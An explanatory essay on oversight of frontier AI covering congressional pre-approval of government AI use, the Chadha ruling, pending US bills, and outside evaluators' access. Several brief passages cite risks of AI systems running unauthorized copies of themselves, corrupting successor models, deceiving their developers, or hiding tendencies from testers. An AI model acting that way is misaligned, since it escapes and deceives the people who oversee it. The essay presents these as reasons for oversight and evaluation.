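# Legislative review and independent evaluation as oversight of advanced AI

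## What legislative review and independent evaluation are

Legislative review and independent evaluation are two ways for outsiders to check an advanced AI system and the people who make or use it. In legislative review, elected lawmakers examine a proposal to deploy a particular system, then vote on whether to allow it. In independent evaluation, people who do not work for the developer test its models or examine how it handles safety, and publish what they find. Lawmakers have the power to forbid a deployment, which evaluators lack, but few lawmakers could judge the technical evidence that evaluators can produce.

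For now, AI developers do much of the checking themselves. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe this as a conflict of interest, because a company competing on speed and capability also decides when its product is too risky to release. They note that consumer products, corporate accounts and food get more rigorous outside scrutiny than AI does.

### Frontier models and deployment

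A model is a trained neural network, and its weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its output. A frontier model is one at or near the best that anyone has built. Brundage and colleagues include general-purpose models and systems that are no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks. By that definition, a model can stop being a frontier model without changing, because newer ones have overtaken it.

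Legislators tend to decide which AI models a law covers by something a company can count, usually the number of arithmetic operations used in training. California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and cover only developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue, while the European Union's heaviest duties start at 10²⁵, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of such laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. The choice of threshold greatly affects how many models qualify. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10²⁶ and around fifteen more between the two thresholds.

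Deployment means putting a system to use. It is external when people outside the developer get access, as with a public chatbot, and internal when the developer uses the system itself, for instance to write code for its next model. A rule that applies only at public release does not cover internal deployment, where some of the worst outcomes could start. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two examples: a misaligned model might start running copies of itself inside the company without authorization, or try to corrupt its successor.

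Organizations that have never trained a model can still deploy AI. A tax office or police force that buys a system and starts using it has deployed it, and may do more harm with it than the developer would.

### Who can hold a developer to account

A legislature can pass laws, call witnesses and control budgets. A government agency can inspect, license or penalize, but only within the powers the legislature has given it. Courts mostly act after the event, when someone sues, and they restrain governments as well as companies. In March 2026, for example, federal judge Rita Lin granted the AI developer Anthropic a preliminary injunction in its dispute with the US Department of Defense, which had designated the company a supply chain risk. An outside evaluator has no legal power, so its influence depends on publishing its findings and on whether customers, regulators or lawmakers act on them.

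People often use "pre-approval" for any scheme in which somebody must agree before a system goes into use, but it covers two different arrangements. In agency review, the legislature has usually voted once to create the power, and a department or regulator then examines each system and decides whether to approve it. In legislative review, lawmakers decide each case themselves. The clearest proposal for legislative review is in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026). It applies to the US government's own use of AI in a few functions that are easy to abuse, not to the release of commercial chatbots. Congress would ban AI in those functions by default and pass an ordinary law each time it lifted the ban for a particular system.

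An agency official normally applies criteria written in advance, and a company that loses can ask a court whether the official stayed within them. A member of Congress, by contrast, can vote no for reasons that nobody could have put in a rule. O'Keefe compares this to a confirmation hearing, where senators weigh a nominee's whole record and disposition, and suggests that lawmakers could judge an AI system's "character" similarly.

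Legislative review is slow. Congress could not review dozens of models a year, as an agency could, which is probably why nearly every pre-approval plan for commercial models relies on an agency. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the three main AI bills before Congress would each set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

Agency review can also rest on voluntary agreements, and in the United States it currently does. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, President Trump's executive order of June 2026 asks companies to show powerful new models to the government before release. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points to Section 3(c), under which nothing in the order authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting." An analysis in Just Security argues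 that a president can't require permits without authority from an existing statute or a new one from Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt to do so.

The framework under the order may not really be voluntary, though. In June 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organizations that the government had vetted. It did so under pressure from the administration, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), and said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, also calls it de facto licensing, and noted in October that the administration had still not published its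 text, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. None of this is legislative review, since no lawmaker voted on GPT-5.6.

### What evaluators do and what they get to see

Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" to mean any activity that measures or analyzes the properties of a model, a system or the organization running it. One example is counting how often a model gives working instructions when a user asks for malware. Verification is the narrower task of confirming whether a single claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. Red teaming means trying to make a system fail or cause harm, as an adversary would. It can prove that a weakness exists, but a failed attempt proves little because a better team might have succeeded.

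An audit checks a company or system against a stated standard and ends in a finding on whether it meets that standard. Under an accord with the White House, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. But their deadline for minimum internal standards on technical safety controls is a month later, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. An auditor who starts work in December may therefore have little to audit those controls against.

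How much an evaluator can learn depends on access. With black-box access, the evaluator can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, the evaluator can also examine the model's weights and internal workings, and so may find a tendency that the model does not show in its answers. Separately, access to documents and staff lets the evaluator read training records and the minutes of safety decisions, and ask engineers whether anyone checks the alarms.

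According to Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, outside testers until recently often saw only the finished model, shortly before release. By then the company may have been using it internally for some time. Apollo adds that many risks depend on procedures as much as on the model. Testing the finished model cannot show, for example, whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs.

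Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, so that readers of an audit can tell how much the auditor took on trust. The levels range from audits that rely heavily on what the company tells the auditors to audits that could rule out serious deception by the company. In January 2026, they placed the best existing practice at the lowest level and judged the top two not yet feasible.

### Three kinds of outside evaluator

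Some evaluators work under contract to the company they examine. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls employee-like access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people from Apollo to spend four months inside OpenAI, looking at training, evaluations and internal deployment. These evaluators, often called embedded evaluators, see the most, but the company sets the terms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

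Other evaluators work for a government. Brundage and colleagues recount that the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. A government evaluator does not need the developer's money, but it may be less independent of its own government. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that officials at the American center, by then renamed CAISSI, had been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). Independence from the government matters most when the government is itself the customer. O'Keefe argues that Congress should have its own technical office rather than depend on CAISI for information about systems that the executive branch wants to use.

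The remaining evaluators work without asking anyone's permission. An academic or a journalist opens an ordinary account, tries to make the public product misbehave, and publishes the result. These researchers are independent of the company, but they have black-box access at best, and the company can revoke it. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed the policies of seven leading developers and found that none fully protected this kind of work. The developers' terms of service often prohibited it, and companies sometimes suspended the accounts of people who reported flaws. The brief recommends a safe harbor, a commitment not to punish researchers who test in good faith.

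### A police agency asks for an AI system

Suppose a national police agency wants an AI system that picks targets for investigation. The system would read tax filings, purchased location data, camera footage and old case files, and give detectives a weekly ranked list of people who may have committed fraud. The case is invented, but O'Keefe describes a similar system and the obvious way to abuse it, which is to search political opponents' lives for crimes while leaving allies alone.

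Under legislative review, the agency could build and test a prototype, but could not use it on real investigations without a vote. It would send lawmakers a proposal covering what the system is, who may operate it, for which crimes, what safeguards would apply, and how it performed in testing. Before voting, lawmakers would want someone other than the agency and its vendor to check those test results.

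The evaluators would start with error rates. Say the country has 10 million adults, and one in a thousand has committed the kind of fraud in question. The system catches 90 percent of the guilty and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the innocent, which sounds excellent. It would then flag 9,000 guilty people and 99,900 innocent ones, or about eleven innocent people for every guilty one. (Even this is optimistic about the measurement. Evaluators would have to learn who is "guilty" from old cases, and old cases reflect whom the police chose to look at.)

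Next they might test for political bias by copying 5,000 made-up files and adding a single detail to each copy, a donation to the opposition party. If the system flags 60 of the originals and 95 of the copies, the donation is causing the extra flags. A red team would then play the dishonest officer and try to get the system to rank a list of opposition donors without leaving a trace in the logs.

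Officials whom voters can remove should decide whether to go ahead. They would have to judge whether catching one fraudster justifies investigating eleven innocent people. That depends on what an investigation involves and how much a society minds, which these numbers don't measure. Lawmakers would also decide whether the police may use purchased location data at all, whether a human must sign off on each name, and whether the permission should lapse after two years.

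Both groups would miss some problems if they worked separately. Suppose supervisors can lower the system's threshold for flagging people in individual districts. The evaluators test their copy at the default setting, and it performs as the vendor promised. The lawmakers read in the proposal that supervisors may "adjust sensitivity to local needs" and see no problem. If the evaluators see that sentence, they can rerun the test at the lowest setting and might find that it flags five times as many innocent people. Lawmakers who see that result can make the agency disclose which districts use the setting, and only then would anyone notice that those districts all vote for the opposition.

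By contrast, a regulator like those proposed in the pending bills would ask whether the system's underlying model was safe enough for its developer to release, but might never ask whether the police should have the system. If it did, one part of the executive branch would be judging another.

### Where things stand in December 2026

No US federal statute requires a developer to get approval from Congress or an agency before releasing a model. O'Keefe's scheme remains a proposal. Five developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI) have agreements that let CAISI test their models before release, according to CSIS. Some duties under state and EU law are in force, mostly to publish a safety framework and to assess and reduce risks. They seldom require a company to give outside evaluators access. California only requires developers to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator,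 and the EU's AI Act lets a company evaluate its own models. Illinois, however, has approved a law that makes outside evaluation compulsory. Most deep access is therefore voluntary, and companies decide how much to give. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the company's first four embedded assessors on 16 November. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but on 18 November NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as apparently much more restrictive than that.

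## The argument for requiring a legislature's approval before deployment

Cullen O'Keefe, director of research at the Institute for Law & AI, published the plan for congressional approval in May 2026. Under the plan, a company could sell a new model without asking Congress, but the FBI could not use that model to pick suspects until Congress passed a law allowing it.

### How the scheme would work

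Congress would first name "Protected Use Cases", the government functions where abuse could threaten the constitutional order and later remedies would do little good. O'Keefe suggests criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence work and military deployments inside the country, but gives no complete list. The scheme would not apply to the many agencies that do none of these things.

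The default ban on AI in those functions would resemble the Posse Comitatus Act, which bars the regular military from domestic law enforcement unless Congress or the Constitution expressly authorizes it.

Congress would grant two exemptions from the AI ban in advance. Narrow AI systems (roughly, software built for one limited task) would be exempt because they seem unlikely to replace enough civil servants to matter. Agencies could also build and test prototypes, since otherwise they would have nothing specific to show Congress. O'Keefe wants generous funding for this work, partly to attract vendors who might otherwise not build a system that lawmakers could reject.

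During testing, the agency would brief the relevant committees and ask them which tests they wanted. It would then submit a detailed proposal, including how Congress could monitor the system. Lawmakers could negotiate and amend any part of the proposal. They would then vote on an ordinary bill, which the president would sign or veto.

The bill would also specify what the agency may change later. O'Keefe would allow updates that keep the system working, improve its interface or strengthen its cybersecurity, but would forbid adapting it to new and riskier uses. Congress might permit a small deployment first and expand it as confidence grew. For especially risky systems, the permission could have a sunset clause and expire on a set date unless Congress renewed it. It could also become void if the agency breached any required safeguard.

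Federal employees who willfully broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties, and so would vendors who willfully helped them. O'Keefe takes these penalties from the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend more than Congress has appropriated. The threat is weaker than it looks because the Justice Department, which brings federal prosecutions, answers to the same president who wanted the system. An official might worry more about prosecution under the next administration, but a president can pardon officials before leaving office.

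### Whether the premises hold

The argument for requiring a legislature's approval begins with the people who carry out a president's orders. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (2026), O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter explain that officials sometimes refuse orders because the law protects employees who won't break it, because a later president's prosecutors might charge those who do, and because they have their own moral and political commitments. Officials also leak, as they did with the Pentagon Papers and the abuses at Abu Ghraib. By default, an AI system would neither refuse nor leak. O'Keefe also argues that because one system might do the work of a whole department, its design could matter as much as the choice of the department's head, whom the Senate has to confirm.

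The historical examples support only part of this. In both the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib, people committed the crimes and others exposed them. Human staff are evidently much better at revealing wrongdoing than at preventing it, so losing their leaks may matter more than losing their restraint. Engineers might be able to build some of that disclosure into AI systems. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether a government system could automatically alert Congress to abuses, or comply with court orders without waiting for an official's permission. Somebody would still have to insist on such features and check that they work, and a vote on each system would give Congress a chance to do so.

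The premise is also partly a forecast. In May, the same three authors wrote that AI had not yet fundamentally changed how the executive branch functions. That is probably a better reason to act early than to wait, because once an agency has replaced its investigators with software, rejecting the software would also stop its investigations.

O'Keefe next claims that Congress cannot write rules for every design choice in advance. Even if an AI system always obeyed the law, the law would have gaps, and anything the system did in them would be legal. This seems right, but it shows only that general rules are insufficient. O'Keefe also wants bright lines, and Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, describe efforts in the Senate to draw some by restricting how the Department of Defense develops and uses AI. If Congress wants to forbid a use altogether,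 it can do so once, without examining any particular system.

Gaps in the rules also do not show that Congress should fill them, since legislatures usually leave that job to agencies. But an agency reviewing the government's own AI would be reviewing its own boss. According to the Institute for Policy Innovation's *The Gorsuch Warning on Slaughter*, the Supreme Court has struck down the law that barred the president from firing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The court concluded that officials who exercise executive power must remain accountable to the president. If so, Congress would struggle to create a regulator inside the executive branch that could refuse the president without its officials risking dismissal. This is a stronger argument for legislative review than the one about gaps, but it applies only to the government's own AI.

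The last premise is that judging one specific system is easier than writing rules for all of them. This is surely true for an evaluator who can test the system. For Congress, the deportation case that the U.S. Supreme Court decided in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) is an awkward precedent. Jagdish Rai Chadha had overstayed a student visa. An immigration judge found after a hearing that he met the legal conditions for staying, including that deportation would cause extreme hardship. The law then let either house of Congress overrule such a decision.

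The House did so in December 1975, about a year and a half after receiving the case and three days before its deadline. Members had no printed copy of the resolution, did not debate it, and did not record their votes. The only explanation came from a subcommittee chairman, who told them that the committee had reviewed 340 cases and thought that Chadha and five others failed the test, "particularly as it relates to hardship". A year earlier, he had assured a colleague that a similar resolution merely confirmed what the attorney general intended, when it did the opposite.

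These cases were about as easy to review individually as any could be, because each involved one person, one file and a short list of criteria. Congress had earlier handled such cases through private bills, each a law for a particular person, but the procedure was clumsy and slow, so it gave most of the work to the attorney general. An AI system for prosecuting Americans would attract far more attention than six immigrants did, and O'Keefe imagines that a small number of systems might eventually run whole departments. Congress could perhaps examine three proposals a year properly, but if it had 340, it would presumably treat them as it treated the immigrants' cases in 1975.

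### Why Congress can't veto a deployment by itself

Chadha challenged the deportation order and won in the U.S. Supreme Court, with seven of the nine justices ruling against the House. The court reasoned that the House's action amounted to making law because it changed the legal position of people outside Congress, including Chadha and the attorney general. Under the Constitution, Congress can make law only if both houses pass the measure and the president has the chance to sign or veto it. The court accepted that a one-house veto might be useful and convenient but held that this did not make it constitutional.

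The ruling effectively invalidated nearly 200 provisions in which Congress had reserved a veto. Justice Byron White, dissenting, thought it left Congress with a "Hobson's choice" between the hopeless task of writing laws specific enough for every circumstance and giving up its lawmaking role to the executive branch and independent agencies. Forty-three years later, O'Keefe describes much the same dilemma about AI.

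The ruling limits how far O'Keefe's comparison with Senate confirmation applies. The Senate can reject a nominee for attorney general by itself only because the Constitution expressly allows it to, in one of four exceptions the court listed. Congress cannot add another exception for software, so an approval has to be a law that both houses pass and the president signs. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Practice*, Congress rewrote several older statutes after the ruling so that approval or disapproval is given by joint resolution, which goes to the president as a bill does.

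Most of O'Keefe's other safeguards look constitutional. The court said that time limits and reporting requirements are well within Congress's power. But the clause that voids an approval after a breach would need careful drafting. If it let a committee or a single house declare a breach, it would probably fail for the same reason the House's veto did. A court could make that finding instead.

### Approval rules and disapproval rules

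Congress could instead adopt a disapproval rule, which would let the president deploy any system unless Congress passes a law to stop it. O'Keefe's scheme is an approval rule. Both rules send every decision through both houses and the president, so both satisfy *Chadha*, but they give very different results when the branches disagree.

Under a disapproval rule, Congress must pass a law to stop a deployment, and a president who wants the system can veto that law. The Congressional Research Service's *Veto Override Procedure in the House and Senate* explains that an override takes two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber. If all 435 representatives and all 100 senators vote, that means 290 and 67, so either 146 representatives or 34 senators can block the override. The president could still use the system if the Senate voted against it by 100 to 0 and the House by 289 to 146.

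Under an approval rule, the president needs Congress to pass a law, which takes a majority in both chambers. In practice, a bill needs more than that in the Senate, where ending debate on most legislation takes 60 votes, as Greene (2026) explains in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* So 41 senators can usually keep the ban in place by refusing to end debate, a tactic known as the filibuster.

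| With every member voting | Disapproval rule | Approval rule |
|---|---|---|
| If Congress does nothing | The deployment goes ahead | The ban stays |
| Votes that stop a system the president wants | 290 representatives and 67 senators | 218 representatives, or 41 senators |
| Votes that let it run | 146 representatives, or 34 senators | 218 representatives and 60 senators |

Greene reports that Democrats will hold 56 seats in the Senate that meets in January 2027. Under a disapproval rule, they would need 11 senators from outside the party to override a veto by President Trump. Under an approval rule, Trump would need 16 Democrats to win approval, even if all 44 other senators supported him.

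However, 41 senators can block approval only because of Senate rules that a simple majority can effectively override, and Greene finds Democrats split over whether to change them. Without the filibuster, a president whose party controlled both chambers could get any system approved on a party-line vote.

Congress can also exempt a specific kind of measure from the filibuster. It has done so for some resolutions to overturn agency regulations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act* (2016). If approval bills were also exempt, a minority of 41 senators would lose the power to block them by refusing to end debate.

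Another advantage of approval rules is that Congress never gives the power away. Legal Planet's *Bring Back the Legislative Veto!!* (2026) explains that the emergency-powers law President Trump later relied on for tariffs originally let the two houses end the use of those powers without the president's agreement. *Chadha* removed that option. In 2019, Congress voted to end the emergency behind Trump's border wall, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the override failed. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in this year's tariff case that such a power "may prove almost impossible for Congress to retrieve." *Delegation Running Ratchet*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, says that Congress can delegate a power with a bare majority but will probably need a supermajority to get it back.

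O'Keefe's ban does not exist yet, and the law creating it would itself face a veto because it would take power from the president. Unless a president were willing to sign it, Congress would have to override a veto once, with 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate.

*Congress Has More Power Than It Thinks* (Dreeben, Sanchez and O'Brien-Powers, 2026) argues that Gorsuch's view underrates what Congress can do with funding, oversight and political pressure. In 2011, Congress used a funding bill to limit transfers of Guantánamo detainees, and President Obama objected but signed it to avoid a lapse in funding. In 2025, the House voted 312 to 112 and the Senate 77 to 20 for a defense bill that repealed two old authorizations for war in Iraq, and Trump signed it. A ban on AI in domestic surveillance might pass the same way, as part of a bill that the president is unwilling to veto. But it is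 easier for a president to give up authorizations for two wars that are over than a tool the president is about to use.

### Gridlock, expertise and partisanship

Congress already struggles to pass laws, and under an approval rule every failure to act would count as a refusal. O'Keefe calls this concern reasonable but argues that automating the executive branch without more aggressive oversight would be disastrous, and that detailed congressional control has precedents. Early Congresses set the exact number of troops and even their daily rations, and Congress is still closely involved in major defense purchases.

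How much harm gridlock does depends on the function. If Congress never approves an AI prosecutor, human prosecutors carry on as before. But the longer Congress delays a system that could detect terrorist plots, the greater the risk that a plot goes undetected. O'Keefe sets no deadline for a vote. A guaranteed vote within, say, 90 days would answer much of this objection, provided that members used that time to review the system more carefully than the House reviewed Chadha's case in a year and a half.

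Members also lack the expertise to judge a neural network. O'Keefe therefore proposes a Congressional AI Research Office, or CAIRO, similar to the former Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on new technology. CAIRO would have separate majority and minority staffs, plus some shared nonpartisan staff. The majority would get more money, with protections for the minority. Staff with security clearances could examine classified systems on secure computers, and members could try prototypes there.

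CAIRO would run some tests itself but rely heavily on evaluations by outsiders and the executive branch, so its staff would have to judge whether those evaluations were sound. The dispute over the 2020 census shows why a second source of evidence matters. As Dreeben and colleagues recount, the commerce secretary told Congress that the Justice Department had asked for a citizenship question, but records from a lawsuit showed that the Commerce Department had prompted the request. The duty to report forced the administration to state a reason, and the lawsuit records were needed to show that the reason was false. An agency's report on its own AI system would likewise need to be checked against evidence from another source.

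Splitting the staff by party also has a drawback: lawmakers might receive two incompatible accounts of the same error rate and vote according to the one from their own party. Still, a minority staff with direct access could warn the public about a system that the majority preferred not to examine. O'Keefe doubts that such resources would wake Congress from its "current slumber".

In partisan bargaining, a minority might hold up a useful system to win something unrelated. Senate Democrats tried a similar tactic in 2026, when they withheld votes for funding the Department of Homeland Security to get limits on immigration enforcement. They had enough votes to block the bill, but according to Dreeben and colleagues, funding resumed after a 76-day lapse without the limits they had sought.

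The opposite failure, in which a president's party approves a system because it would target the other party, looks more dangerous. O'Keefe and colleagues describe Congress as driven more by partisanship than by loyalty to its own constitutional powers. If the majority is united, the minority would have little protection beyond the filibuster, publicity and whatever safeguards it can negotiate. That is still more than opponents have now, since an agency can adopt such a system without a vote.

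### Updates and categories

Software changes much faster than statutes. O'Keefe's list of permitted modifications handles bug fixes and security patches well enough, but it is unclear whether it covers the most important kind of update, in which an agency replaces the model inside an approved system with the vendor's next one. Although this looks like maintenance because the interface, users and purpose stay the same, the new model may behave differently in the cases that worried Congress, and the test results that persuaded lawmakers describe the old model.

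A 1974 law offers a possible compromise. Congress passed it to control presidents who refused to spend money it had appropriated, as White recounted in his *Chadha* dissent. The law required new legislation before a president could cancel spending permanently, but let temporary delays take effect unless one house objected. Congress could likewise require its approval for each new system, but let a change of model take effect after new outside tests unless Congress objected. Since *Chadha*, an objection would require a joint resolution, which the president can veto, so in practice the president would win most disputes over these changes.

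O'Keefe warns that categories that are too broad will hamper the government, while categories that are too narrow will let abuses through. The exemption for narrow AI may be the weakest point. The hypothetical police system that ranks people for fraud investigations might well count as narrow, because it does one task and detectives still do the investigating. But it could also put every opposition donor at the top of the list. O'Keefe exempts narrow systems because they displace few officials, but willing officials can use a narrow system to do what the scheme is supposed to prevent. It would be safer to base the exemption on what a system can do to people than on how many jobs it replaces.

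The term "testing" has a similar problem, since an agency could run a two-year pilot on real suspects and call it development. O'Keefe recognizes this risk but thinks careful drafting can manage it. Recent experience with the 1974 law is less encouraging. Dreeben and colleagues report that in 2025 the Trump administration asked to cancel foreign aid with fewer than 45 days left in the fiscal year, although the law gives Congress 45 days to respond. A drafter might define testing to exclude any use that affects a real investigation and limit how long it may last.

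### Whether the argument extends to private releases

The argument for requiring a legislature's approval before the government deploys AI applies only partly to private companies. Rules can't foresee every choice a private developer makes, and evaluators can test a commercial model as readily as a government one. But a company that releases a chatbot does not replace the officials who restrain a president. It also doesn't appoint its own regulator, so the conflict of interest that makes an agency a poor judge of government AI is much weaker when the agency judges commercial AI.

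Voting on private products would also raise a problem that Justice Lewis Powell saw in *Chadha*. Powell agreed with the majority's result, but his reason was that the House had acted like a court, deciding the rights of particular people without giving them a hearing or being bound by established rules. A vote on whether one company may sell its model would come close to that. A legislature's freedom to refuse for unwritten reasons is useful when the government is the applicant, but refusing a business that way would look arbitrary if its competitor had recently been approved.

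Direct replies to O'Keefe are hard to find, and most published criticism of pre-approval is about agencies. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complains that under the executive order of June 2026 nobody knows what made certain models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. It expects agency vetting to become politicized and the industry to capture the regulator. Congress would decide more publicly, but its members would not have to state a standard either, and companies can lobby them too. O'Keefe and colleagues listed congressional approval of individual government systems among their open research questions, and asked how Congress could make informed judgments about safety.

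China requires review before public AI services launch, but officials rather than a legislature make the decision. According to the James Madison Institute, an American think tank, the rules began as a light registration requirement, but regulators then started withholding approval until a model satisfied them on safety and on "core socialist values". That is a warning about giving the state a veto over what citizens may use, but it doesn't apply directly to O'Keefe's scheme, which restrains the state.

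The two kinds of deployment overlap when the government buys AI from private companies. Goodwin and Salem (2026) argue that relying on these companies moves policymaking out of Congress and into procurement contracts, with no public input. Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense arose from such a contract, after the company refused to let the department use its model for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Under O'Keefe's scheme, if domestic surveillance were a Protected Use Case, the department would have needed a vote in Congress even if Anthropic had agreed.

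## What the bills before the US Congress would require

All the main AI bills before Congress would have executive agencies review particular systems and decide on them, without a vote by lawmakers. The bills differ in what a company must do before releasing a model. The mildest would require it to enroll in a testing program, and the strictest would require it to get the government's permission.

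To compare the bills, suppose testers find that a new model can plan and carry out an attack on a power grid, and the developer wants to release it anyway.

### S. 2938: taking part is enough

The oldest of the bills is S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a program for testing AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over the system's code, training data, weights and details of how they trained it. They could not deploy a covered system without meeting these duties, and a violation would cost at least $1 million a day.

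A developer would not have to pass any test, though. In the power-grid case, the department would describe the danger in a formal report to the developer and recommend ways to contain it. The developer could then release the model immediately. The bill also doesn't require testing to finish before release. An energy secretary might argue that a company isn't participating if it releases a model halfway through the tests, but the bill doesn't define "participate", so a court would have to decide.

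The ban on deployment covers only systems that leave the developer's custody, so internal use is exempt. But the duty to take part applies as soon as a company takes steps to start a training run. The department could therefore demand the weights of a model that the company uses only internally and find that the model deceives its operators, but the bill would give the department no power to stop the company from using it.

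The program in S. 2938 would be compulsory, and its stated purpose is to give Congress data on which to base later rules. The department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing, within 360 days of the bill becoming law. If the program took its full 90 days to start, that would leave 270 days for testing before the plan was due. The department would update the plan every year. It would also have to develop options for government control, including nationalization, in case artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

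Congress would vote only on the definition of the systems covered. The energy secretary could propose a replacement for the 10²⁶ threshold, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. This approval rule resembles the one in O'Keefe's proposal for government AI, but applies to a category of systems. The drawback is that training methods keep improving, and if a developer built a dangerous model with fewer operations than the threshold, the department could not cover it until both houses and the president agreed.

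Under the bill, the program would arrange third-party assessments "to the extent feasible". These would be classified, so the public would probably never read them. The bill would give outside evaluators no right to publish and no protection from lawsuits.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

In the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan first proposed a much broader bill, the Great American AI Act. The 269-page discussion draft, released on 4 June 2026, would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It relied on independent verification organizations, private bodies that the government would license to check the most powerful models. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an article by supporters in the Washington Examiner, compared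 this to an independent crash test. CAISI, the government's testing center, would consult other agencies and outside experts and decide how much risk was acceptable. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could go to court.

The draft nearly failed because it would override state laws, which is known as preemption. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety proposed so far, but thought preemption made it worse than nothing as written. Republican Chip Roy called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

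Seven weeks after the draft appeared, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced its core as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft's list of safety incidents left out models that deceive their developers, and its definition of "catastrophic risk" did not require the harm to come from a single incident. The July bill includes such deception, but it counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in property damage. A hundred separate cyberattacks that each did $20 million of damage would not qualify, despite a total of $2 billion.

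All developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on each new model before or when they release it. The report would cover the model's intended uses and the results of any assessment of catastrophic risk. No official would have to read the report before the release. The developer of the power-grid model would have to disclose its own assessment of the danger, minus permitted redactions, and could release the model the same day.

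Larger companies would also face outside checks. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need to publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It would have to hire an auditor each year to check whether it had followed the framework. If its revenue exceeded $5 billion and its AI spending reached $10 billion, it would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework and its safeguards were good enough.

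The July bill defines acceptable mitigation as enough to make a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model is expected to bring $100 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so on a literal reading the model passes easily. Most people would presumably want a lower chance of disaster, and those who benefit might not be those who bear the risk.

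Neither outside check would have to happen before a model's release. Verifiers would report at least every six months, so a company could launch a model in March that its verifier first covered in June. If new information showed that an earlier favorable finding no longer held, the verifier would have seven days to report it. The Commerce Department could also order an extra assessment at any time. These provisions would make it more likely that someone notices a dangerous model. The "crash test" comparison also overstates what the July text requires. Verifiers would judge a company's safeguards and procedures, but the text does not specifically require them to test each model.

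The FRONTIER Act goes further than S. 2938 on internal use. It would require verifiers to cover catastrophic risks from models that a company uses internally, and large developers to send the government a summary of those risks about every three months.

### What verifiers could see and publish

The July FRONTIER Act would give a verifier a right of access to unredacted records, staff, systems and anything else "reasonably necessary" for its work. That phrase probably covers model weights, but S. 2938 names them explicitly, which leaves less room for dispute. Developers could impose security rules on verifiers if the rules were narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. In its report, the verifier would have to describe any material limit on its access.

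The developer could not quietly soften a bad report, because the verifier would send it to the government and the company at the same time. The company would then publish a summary and a redacted copy, and explain each redaction. Federal and participating state attorneys general could ask the Commerce Department to review a redaction that they thought too broad. An improper redaction would seem to breach the duty to publish, which carries a penalty of up to $1 million a day. (The same sum is the minimum penalty in S. 2938 and the maximum here.)

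The developer would choose the verifier, which gives verifiers a reason to be lenient. The bill counters this mainly through the verifier's license. The department would have to revoke the license if a model the verifier had approved turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the flaw and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. A cautious verifier would therefore report every weakness it found. That is better than reporting too few, though the trivial findings could make the serious ones harder to spot.

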